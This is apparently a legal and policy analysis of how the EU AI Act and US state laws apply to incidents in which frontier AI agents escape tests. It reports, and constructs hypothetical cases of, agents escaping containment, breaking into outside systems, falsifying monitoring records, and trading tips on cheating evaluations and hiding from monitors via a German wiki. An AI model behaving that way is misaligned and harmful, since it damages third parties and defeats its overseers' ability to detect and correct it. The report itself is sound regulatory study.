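Article 2(8) gives a company little help when it tests a model it has already released, since the exemption covers only activity before release. The Commission's case against Anthropic could therefore depend on whether the models were released before the tests. Euronews reported that the summer's incidents happened before the models reached the EU market. But *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) names Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 as two of the three Anthropic models and describes only the third as unreleased. If Anthropic was already offering either named model in the EU when it was tested, the exemption would probably not cover that test. Even free early access for a few European customers might count as offering the model.

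The Commission would still have to show that the company had broken a duty. The duty to report applies only if there has been a serious incident, which the Act defines by its results, such as a death or serious harm to property (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). A break-in that the victim stops early might cause no such harm.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission evidently thinks that an escape from a test can be reportable, since it has said that OpenAI should have reported the RubyGems incident. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission makes clear that a company can file a report without admitting wrongdoing.

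Suppose the company builds a model purely for its own research, and the model breaks into a bank in Brazil, harming only non-Europeans. This has no effect on the EU market, so it does not meet the official's condition. The lifecycle view adds little, because the company never places the model on the market. The Act also defines systemic risk by its impact on the Union market.

If the company later sold the model in France, the Commission could ask about the Brazilian break-in, which would be good evidence that the company had managed the model's risks badly. Until then, the incident would be a matter for Brazilian and American authorities. American regulators are already looking into the summer's real incidents. The FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic its own demands for documents on 14 October, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny.

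### The effects doctrine and the Intel ruling

The Commission official's argument resembles the effects doctrine, the principle that a state may regulate conduct abroad that has significant effects on its own territory. The EU applies this principle in competition law, where the Court of Justice endorsed it in *Intel v Commission* (C-413/14 P) in September 2017.

The Commission fined the American chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009. It found that Intel had used rebates and payments to discourage computer makers from using chips from its rival AMD. Some of the deals were with Lenovo, a Chinese company, and concerned chips for delivery in China. Intel argued that the EU had no authority over those deals.

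The Court disagreed, holding that EU competition law applies to conduct abroad if it will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU, and that probable effects are enough. It also refused to consider the Lenovo deals in isolation, because they belonged to a wider strategy to keep Lenovo laptops with AMD chips off the market, including in Europe. The Court did send the case back to the lower court, but over a separate question about how to judge whether the rebates could harm competition.

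The Hugging Face attack could meet this test. Any effect on European customers was immediate, but whether it was substantial depends on how many customers the attack affected and how badly. The Commission therefore has good reason to keep asking where the incidents affected the EU.

Foreseeability is harder to judge because OpenAI, unlike Intel with its deals, did not plan the attack. But a developer that tests whether agents can hack should foresee that they may hack someone if they escape, and OpenAI's models had already escaped from a test in May. After July, any developer would struggle to argue that such an escape was unforeseeable.

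The ruling supports the EU's power to regulate a foreign test that harms Europeans, but it doesn't show that EU lawmakers used that power in the AI Act. The competition rules that the Commission enforced against Intel come from the EU's treaties and contain no exemption for research or testing. They can also apply to a company that has never placed a product on the European market, whereas the AI Act's model rules apply only to providers that place a model on that market.

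### The limit in Google v CNIL

The Court of Justice dealt with that difference between having a power and using it in *Google v CNIL* (C-507/17, September 2019). The case concerned people's right to have search engines remove certain links from the results of searches for their names. France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, had ordered Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine worldwide, and fined it €100,000 when it refused.

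The Court accepted that a link visible outside the EU could have immediate and substantial effects on a person inside it, so EU lawmakers could have required worldwide removal. But it found nothing in the legislation to show that they had chosen to. EU law required Google to remove the links only from its versions for EU countries, and to prevent or seriously discourage people in the EU from finding them through other versions. The Court added that EU law did not forbid worldwide removal, so a national authority could still order it in a suitable case.

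If the Court took the same approach to the AI Act, it would ask whether lawmakers had chosen to cover tests in foreign laboratories. OpenAI could point out that Article 2(8) expressly exempts testing, whereas the legislation in Google's case just did not mention worldwide removal. The Commission could answer that lawmakers must have had foreign laboratories in mind, because the Act covers both foreign providers and risks from a model's development.

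The Commission has the stronger argument for models already on sale in Europe, and the companies have the stronger one for unreleased models. If an unreleased model being tested in the United States harms only people in Brazil, both judgments count against the Commission. There is no effect in the EU to justify its involvement, and nothing in the Act suggests that lawmakers meant to prevent such harm.

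### Who could settle the dispute

The Commission could clarify its position fairly quickly by issuing a guideline on Article 2(8). According to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, stakeholders have asked for clearer guidance on the Act's research exemptions, especially in areas such as pre-clinical research and product development. Guidance written for them might not cover escaped agents. Interoperable Europe, an EU website, lists serious-incident reporting among the subjects of guidance planned for 2026, but that guidance concerns high-risk AI systems.

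To be useful to frontier developers, a guideline would have to specify whether an unreleased version counts as part of a model already on sale, and whether the exemption ends when a model escapes. Companies would then know what the Commission intended to enforce, but the guideline would not bind the courts.

Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the current text. The question would most likely reach it if the Commission fined OpenAI or Anthropic and the company challenged the fine, first in the EU's General Court and then on appeal. A company could start the dispute earlier by refusing to answer questions about its tests, but it could be fined for refusing. A national court hearing a victim's claim could also refer the question to the Court of Justice if the claim depended on the AI Act.

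Any of these routes would probably take years. The Court ruled on the Lenovo deals more than eight years after the Commission fined Intel, and on Google's case three and a half years after the CNIL fined the company. Developers will release many new models in that time.

The companies could also avoid a judgment by offering the Commission binding commitments on how they contain their tests. The Commission would get much of what it wants, but the meaning of Article 2(8) would remain unsettled for later developers. The European Parliament and the member states' governments could settle it by amending the article. An amendment would also be the surest way to cover powerful models that a developer keeps for its own use and never intends to sell.

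## How far do the reporting duties of different governments overlap?

The Californian company may have to report an escaped agent to California as well as to the EU. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report certain incidents. New York will require the same from January 2027, and the White House invites developers to submit models for testing before release. A company can reuse much of its risk assessment across all these governments. Incident reports overlap far less, because the state laws mainly cover deaths, injuries and disasters, while the EU's list of reportable incidents is much longer.

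### Five sets of rules compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

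That version of New York's RAISE Act is milder than the original, which allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. It also follows California's law closely. Gluck found in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the two states define a reportable incident identically.

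| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | White House framework | South Korea AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, finalised August 2026 | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| Models | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | Closed models with top capabilities and security risks; exact test secret | At least 10^26 operations, plus other criteria |
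| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million a year for most duties | $500 million a year for most duties | None known | None for the safety duties |
| Who receives the developer's reports | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Federal agencies | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Reportable incidents | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law; disrupted critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach | Death or injury from loss of control or tampering with weights; catastrophe; dangerous deception of the developer | Same as California | No published duty | No separate duty to report each incident |
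| First deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | None published | None |
| What the public sees | Summaries of safety documents, where needed to manage risk | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Nothing | No duty to publish safety results |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | None | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

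Britain has no binding reporting law for frontier models, and its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with developers. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with the government but sets no penalties.

Because the computing thresholds differ, a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train falls into the EU's class with systemic risk, but neither state law covers it. California would require a report only if training had taken more than three times as much computing power. Frontier developers below the $500 million revenue threshold must still report incidents in both states, although the civil penalties apply only to large developers.

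South Korea's law applies to foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users. A company with a covered model must assess and reduce its risks, run a system for monitoring and handling safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. Large foreign companies also need a representative in Korea, much as they do in the EU. A company that neglects the safety duties can be fined only if it ignores an order to correct the problem, and the government promised at least a year without fines.

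### Safety plans and reports on new models

California and New York both require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the day they release a new frontier model, developers must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Most developers already publish a document called a model card with a new model. Both states accept the model card as the report if it contains this information, so one document can satisfy both.

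Companies that sign the EU's Code prepare similar documents but send them to officials. According to METR's comparison of frontier AI laws, they give the AI Office their safety framework, and a report on each model before selling it in the EU. The report must describe the model's architecture and explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, neither of which the states require. Officials therefore learn more under the Code than under the state laws, while the public learns less.

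The lists of risks largely match, except that the EU adds harmful manipulation and the states add crimes, such as theft or extortion, that a model commits without human supervision. The Californian company could write one assessment covering all these risks, then publish a short version in California and send a longer one to the EU.

A company would save the most money if it could use the same tests everywhere, but complying with the state laws doesn't guarantee that it will have run any tests that satisfy the EU. Gluck notes that neither state explicitly requires particular tests. The EU's Code is more specific. For example, it recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, and in most cases it calls for outside evaluators for each new frontier model.

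Both states can penalise a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. If the developer copied its European promises into that framework, California's attorney general could enforce them.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. According to METR, the auditor checks whether the company wrote, published and followed its framework, but does not judge whether its models are safe. An Illinois audit could therefore help the AI Office verify that a company had followed its framework, but it couldn't replace the evaluation that Article 55 of the AI Act requires.

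### The states count far fewer incidents

SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control.
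- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The first three require actual harm, and the threshold for the second is very high. Suppose a poisoner uses the Californian company's model to plan a murder and kills ten people. Under the EU's Code the company would have ten days to report the deaths, but in California it would have no duty to report them, because ten deaths are too few to count as a catastrophe and the company never lost control of its model.

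Similarly, the Code gives a developer five days to report the theft of a model's weights, a major concern for security agencies. California and New York require a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, or to a catastrophe. By then, the thieves may have had the model for months. An automated cyberattack that did $300 million of damage would fall below the states' threshold, but would probably count as serious harm to property in the EU.

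The state laws go further than the AI Act on deception by a model, because they require the developer to report it even if it harms no one. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, so if a model disabled its developer's monitoring and did nothing else, that might not qualify. The state laws also clearly cover models that a company uses internally and never sells, while lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act does.

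Large developers must also send both states a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Officials could learn about a worrying model this way before it caused an incident. But the company writes the assessment, and the summary does not have to include every failed test.

### A federal framework that the public cannot read

The federal government has a separate arrangement under an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the order sets up classified benchmarks, administered by the National Security Agency, and a period for the government to review models before release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity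 Defenses* (2026) points out that the order expressly does not authorise anyone to require a licence or advance approval.

Officials finished the framework in August and showed it to more than a dozen companies at the White House. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that developers would give the government and selected partners up to 30 days' access to models before release. Whether the framework covers a model depends on the model's skill at cyberattack and defence, but the exact threshold is secret. The framework excludes models with openly available weights. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it also lacks a clear definition of "state-of-the-art" capabilities.

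The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The known parts concern testing before release, so they overlap with the EU's duty to evaluate models but hardly with its duty to report incidents. Participating companies may have agreed to share more, but outsiders can't check.

Participation may also be less voluntary than it looks. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June supports Ji's point. For a European official, though, such pressure is a poor substitute for a written duty, because no one outside the government can predict when it will be used or what a company will have to disclose.

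It is also unclear whether Europeans will benefit from the testing. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that nobody knew whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner with early access to models. The EU declined to comment.

### One break-in, hour by hour

An invented case shows how these duties apply together. In March 2027 the Californian company tests how well one of its models can hack. The model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and the company already sells it in New York and Germany. During the test, the model escapes its test environment and breaks into a payroll-software firm in Denver, whose customers include employers in New York and Germany. It copies some of the firm's passwords but no personal data. Nobody is hurt, and no wages are paid late.

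An engineer notices the problem at nine o'clock on Monday morning and stops the test. The reporting deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the problem, so the hours before that don't count.

| Hours after discovery | Deadline | Must the company report? |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | California and New York: imminent risk of death or serious injury | No. Nobody is in danger. |
| 48 | EU: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No. The payroll firm kept working, and it is not critical infrastructure. |
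| 72 | New York: critical safety incident | No. There is no death, injury or catastrophe. |
| 120 (5 days) | EU: serious cybersecurity breach | Probably yes. |
| 360 (15 days) | California: critical safety incident | No, for the same reason as in New York. |
| 360 (15 days) | EU: serious harm to property, health or rights | Only if the company discovers such harm. |

The American company therefore probably owes one report about its model's attack on the Colorado firm, to the AI Office in Brussels. If it did not resolve the incident quickly, it would also owe the AI Office updates and a final report. California and New York might learn of the break-in from the next quarterly summary, if the company's assessment of internal risks discussed it.

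The federal framework contains no published duty to report the break-in. If the company also serves Korean users and the model meets Korea's other criteria, the company's incident-handling system should cover the break-in, which may then appear in the results the company sends the ministry. Korea sets no deadline for reporting this break-in to the ministry.

Even in the EU, the developer could dispute whether it has to report the incident. An agent breaking into a payroll firm's computers sounds like a serious cybersecurity breach, but the developer could argue that the copied passwords harmed nobody if the firm changed them in time. The testing exemption would probably not help the developer, because the model was already on sale.

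The RAISE Act applies if someone develops, deploys or operates the model in New York, so the victim's customers there make no difference. The German customers matter more because they help connect the break-in to the EU. If the agent had copied German employees' personal data, the company would have to consider the EU's 15-day deadline for breaches of fundamental-rights law. The German employers might also have to notify their data-protection authorities, generally within 72 hours of learning of the copying.

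If the facts were slightly different, the company would also have to file two American reports. Suppose that 40 hours after the discovery, the engineer finds that the agent had sent false records to the company's monitoring system to hide its escape. If this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, it is a critical safety incident even though nobody was hurt. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception would probably not apply, because the company was testing the agent's ability to hack.

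New York's 72 hours would then end at hour 112, at 1 a.m. on Saturday. The EU report would be due eight hours later, and California's at hour 400, more than 16 days after the break-in was discovered. All three reports would concern the same week, but those to New York and California would cover the deception, while the one to the AI Office would cover the damage in Denver, its cause and the company's response.

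The developer decides whether the false records show a materially increased risk. A cautious company would report the deception, but one worried about bad publicity could call it a minor fault in an experiment. State officials would have trouble challenging that decision if they never heard of the incident.

### The German wiki

In a real incident in 2026 with a similar result, OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming, and used it for about two months to pass messages to each other. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes the findings of the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers. The agents exchanged tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluations, hacking, and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a way for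 the others to find a backup page.

OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, after Reuters reported it. The company called it misalignment, meaning an AI system had failed to follow human intentions. It argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such events and promised a disclosure framework within weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed the EU's Code, which does set reporting deadlines, but acknowledges that a wiki filled with agents does not fit neatly into any of the Code's categories.

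Two days later the European Commission confirmed it had received a report from OpenAI on the wiki. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when it had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Regnier added that reports are "not just a tick-box" and must describe a company's planned measures precisely.

Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported on time without knowing the date and when the company learned what its agents were doing. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it. The Nightingale researchers found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that employees had noticed and shut the agents down. If OpenAI learned of the problem in June or July and the 15-day deadline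 applied, a report in September would have been late. If no deadline in the Code fitted the incident, the Commission would have to decide what "without undue delay" meant.

Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said which duty the report was meant to satisfy. OpenAI may have concluded that it had to report the incident, or it may have sent the report as a precaution because the Commission was already asking questions about Hugging Face.

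No American law seems to have required a similar report. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States "wouldn't actually cover these events". Johnston wants lawmakers to expand the laws so that the public hears about the next incident.

Johnston is almost certainly right about the first three kinds of incident under SB 53, since the agents did not kill or injure anyone or do $1 billion of damage. It is less clear whether the provision on deception applied, because the agents traded advice on hiding from human monitors. The law covers only deception of the developer, so fooling the wiki's moderators would not count. OpenAI would also have had to conclude that the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. New York's law wasn't yet in force and would not have changed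 the answer.

US Representative Pat Ryan of New York wrote on X that, after the Hugging Face attack, he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. Alex Bores, a member of New York's State Assembly, then asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, Nolan writes. If Ryan's account is right, European officials received information that members of Congress had requested but not obtained. The AI Act can oblige a company to answer, unlike a letter from two members of Congress.

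### RubyGems and the limits of self-reporting

OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the EU but didn't report the RubyGems incident in May, which the Commission says the Act required it to do. Either the Commission thinks an escape can be reportable without obvious damage, or it knows of damage it hasn't made public. If it holds to the first, broader reading, the Denver break-in would be reportable too, and developers would have to send the EU many reports that have no American counterpart.

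Companies will probably make fewer mistakes if regulators publish examples of what to report. The Commission issued a reporting template in November 2025, but a template mainly helps a company that has already decided to report. The duty also depends on the provider noticing the problem, which The Next Web calls an obvious weakness. It credits outside researchers, rather than OpenAI or the AI Office, with finding the wiki.

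A company outside SB 53's reporting duty can still be investigated under American law. The Next Web reports that by September, California's attorney general was investigating the Hugging Face attack and 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve evidence. But such an investigation starts after officials learn of an incident, and a reporting duty is meant to ensure that they learn of it.

### When a federal report can replace a state one

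SB 53 already allows one government's rules to substitute for another's, though only within the United States. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and if its purpose is to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.

The arrangement would work as follows:

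1. The office designates a federal rule.
2. The company declares that it intends to follow that rule instead of California's own reporting requirements.
3. As long as the company meets the federal standard, California treats it as complying with the state's incident-reporting section.
4. If the company breaks the federal standard, it also breaks California law.

The company might not have to send California anything, because the federal rule need not require reports to the state. The company would still have to publish its safety framework and its reports on new models. If the federal rule later became weaker than California's, the office would have to withdraw the designation.

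New York has copied this clause, but it requires a developer that follows a designated federal rule to send the state a copy of each incident report at the same time as it reports to federal authorities. New York would therefore accept the federal form and deadline but still receive every report.

By late 2026, neither state had much to designate. Congress had passed no general law on frontier models, and the known parts of the White House framework concern testing. But guidance documents also qualify, so the states would not have to wait for Congress. If CAISI, the American testing body, published incident-reporting guidelines at least as strict as California's, California could designate them even if they were voluntary elsewhere. State law would then bind any company that chose to follow them.

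The EU could adapt New York's version of the clause more easily than California's. The AI Office could accept an American form as long as it received a copy and the American rule was at least as strict as the EU's. The current state rules would not be strict enough for most kinds of incident.

### Washington's campaign against state laws

The state laws may also disappear before the EU can decide whether to recognise them. In December 2025 Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP. The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026).

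The order can't repeal SB 53, because a president can't cancel a state law by decree. A court could strike the law down if it found a conflict with the Constitution or a federal statute, and a state that needed broadband money might weaken its own rules. The Colorado case is a poor guide to how SB 53 would fare, since it concerns discrimination rather than reports about catastrophic risks.

Congress could remove the state laws more directly by passing a federal law that overrides them (pre-emption). By its own terms, SB 53 would not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empted it. Two 2026 drafts of such a law would affect the EU's options very differently.

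The first proposal came in June from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If Congress removed the states' reporting duties without creating federal ones at least as strong, the EU would have less to recognise than it has now.

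*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a tougher draft that Senate negotiators worked on in September. It would also override state AI laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, a power that goes beyond anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The EU might benefit if a federal law replaced the state laws, because it could deal with one regulator instead of officials in California, New York and Illinois. It would still need to know whether that regulator received incident reports, since a power to block releases does little about a model that escapes during a test.

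OpenAI wants a single federal standard to replace the state laws. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has reportedly suggested that California, New York and Illinois first pass similar laws, which Congress could then adopt for the whole country. Anthropic opposes removing the state laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong.

Lehane's plan would suit the EU fairly well if Congress adopted the state rules intact, since European officials could study how those rules had worked before deciding whether to trust the federal version. But it would also write the states' narrow definition of an incident into federal law, so US law would still not require developers to report the wiki, or probably the Denver break-in without the false records.

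### What the EU and California would give up

If the EU accepted Californian incident filings in place of its own, it would mainly lose reports that California doesn't require. The company would file nothing in California about the ten poisonings, the stolen weights or the original Denver break-in, so the AI Office would hear about them only from someone else. The EU would also lose reports on models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

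If the EU accepted California's report instead of its own for incidents that both laws cover, it would lose time and detail. Suppose a company loses control of a model and someone in Lyon dies. The Code allows ten days for a first report, while California allows fifteen unless lives are still at imminent risk. California's form asks for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Later corrections are optional. The EU requires regular updates and a root cause analysis, which its officials would need to judge whether the same failure could happen again.

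The AI Office might not see the Californian filing. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law and lets officials share them with the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not list foreign regulators. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", a vague phrase that might include the AI Office. The simplest solution would be to require the company to send the AI Office a copy, just as New York plans to require copies of federal reports.

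The EU would also lose most of its leverage if it gave up its own fines, since California's maximum is only $1 million per violation. It could avoid this by accepting the form but still fining companies that fail to file it.

California would give up less by accepting European incident reports. The EU's deadlines for reporting deaths and injuries are no longer than California's 15 days, and its reports contain more information. The main exception is California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life. The EU's shortest deadline is two days and applies only to critical infrastructure, so California would want to keep its own emergency rule.

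California would also have to keep its rule on deception, because a report of falsified monitoring records could be its earliest warning that a model was becoming hard to control. It would also have to keep its rules for models that the company never sells in Europe, because California covers them from the start of training and the AI Act may never apply to them.

Accepting EU reports would make California depend on EU decisions as well. In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and they could also weaken the reporting duty. California would treat a breach of a designated federal rule as a breach of state law. If it did the same for the EU duty, its judges might have to decide what Article 2(8) exempts before any European court had. The legislature would also have to amend SB 53, because the existing clause covers only federal rules.

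The public would lose the most if California extended the arrangement from incidents to reports on new models. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a frontier model. In the EU, developers send their reports to the AI Office and have to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

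## Does American law forbid giving the EU what it asks for?

The Californian company can send a separate report to every government that wants one, unless American law forbids it. As of early December 2026, American law generally does not stop a developer from answering the European Commission. The main exception is classified information. For 18 days in June 2026, an export order also barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and the Commerce Department says it may impose the restrictions again.

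A company may face three kinds of obstacle in the United States to giving the EU what it asks for. A legal prohibition means that handing something over would break American law. A legal risk means that the company can legally hand it over but could face consequences later, such as a lawsuit. Political pressure means that American officials want the company to refuse, although no law requires it to.

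| American obstacle | EU demand it affects most | Kind of obstacle | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on technical data | Model report, source code | Prohibition, but only for listed technology | Licence or exception |
| Export control on model weights | A copy of the weights | Prohibition on paper, unenforced as of mid-2026 | Licence or exception |
| Commerce Department letter about a named model | Direct access to the model | Prohibition while in force | Licence or exemption |
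| Classified test results | Model report | Prohibition | Release by the US government, or a substitute test |
| Confidentiality terms with CAISI | Model report | Legal risk | CAISI's consent |
| Trade secrets | Model report, source code | Legal risk | Confidential treatment in Brussels |
| American lawsuits and investigations | Incident report | Legal risk | Careful drafting; no licence exists |
| Informal requests from officials | Direct access to the model | Political pressure | Negotiation |

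### Technical data and model weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of products with both civilian and military uses. Its rules also cover "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Emailing a controlled design to Brussels counts as an export, and so does showing it to a French engineer in San Francisco, which is called a deemed export.

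Whether the company needs a licence depends on the information, the destination and the recipient. Information that is not on the BIS control list can generally be sent to Belgium without one, and published information is outside the rules. An incident report that gives the date, the harm and the cause would therefore rarely need a licence. A model report is more detailed, but before June 2026 Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

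Companies need to take more care with hacking code, because BIS controls some technology for software that breaks into computers. It exempts information shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, but a report to the AI Office might not fit that exemption, because the Office doesn't repair anyone's systems. A company could leave the working code out of its report, since the Office can understand an attack without being able to repeat it.

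In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put a separate export control on model weights. It requires a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to JD Supra. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. By mid-2026 BIS had still not formally removed the rule from the federal regulations, Miller & Chevalier found. Companies have had to judge how much risk they run by ignoring it, according to Pillsbury.

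A newer rule on computing power has been in force since 19 November 2026. Among other things, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS's announcement (2026) describes restrictions on remote access to chips and servers and does not mention model weights. A developer would be wise to get written confirmation from BIS before sending any weights abroad.

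American law will probably never have to block a transfer of model weights to the EU, because the AI Act does not routinely require developers to hand them over, and the Commission can evaluate a model through an API while the weights stay in the United States. The Diffusion Rule also contained an exception for recipients in 18 allied countries, including Belgium, so the AI Office in Brussels could probably have used it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, might not have been able to, because its headquarters are in Athens and Greece was not one of the 18.

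### The order that cut off foreign users

Until June 2026, companies had good reason to think that foreigners could use an American model through an API without a licence. BIS had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred.

On 12 June the Commerce Department took the opposite position in a letter to Anthropic. It required a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was on sale to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

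The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still complied, and because it could not reliably check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

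Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce often sends such letters about chip sales to China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the letter also applied to foreign staff inside the United States, whose employer might have built the model into its own software.

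Mayer Brown doubts that the letter was lawful. One of its two legal bases allows temporary controls on emerging technologies. The other concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for a worldwide restriction. Congress was also considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which Mayer Brown reads as a sign that BIS did not yet have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, so the courts may never decide whether it was lawful.

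A developer cannot safely ignore an order even if its lawyers think the order is weak, because a wilful breach of the export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison. While the letter was in force, it prohibited giving European officials access to the two models, but it did not obviously cover written reports about them.

### How the EU obtained access to Mythos

The EU had been seeking access since well before the order. Anthropic unveiled an early version, Mythos Preview, in April 2026 and shared it through Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Landauro reported for Reuters that by 11 May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing possible access. LaCasse writes in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic had also declined to meet members of the European Parliament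 and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

OpenAI was quicker to offer access to its cybersecurity tools, and the Commission announced the offer on 11 May. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs the company's work with governments, had written to the Commission and the member states. OpenAI had its own reasons to do so. It could win customers while its rival hesitated, and a month earlier the Commission had said that ChatGPT should count as a large search engine under the Digital Services Act.

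Both companies faced the same export rules in May, so those rules do not explain why only one made an offer. Anthropic may have thought its model too dangerous to share widely, and American officials may have privately discouraged it from sharing. The Commission said publicly only that Anthropic was not yet ready to discuss access.

At the end of May, before the export order arrived, Anthropic told the Commission that it would admit ENISA to Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Pisonero Hernández reports in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure.

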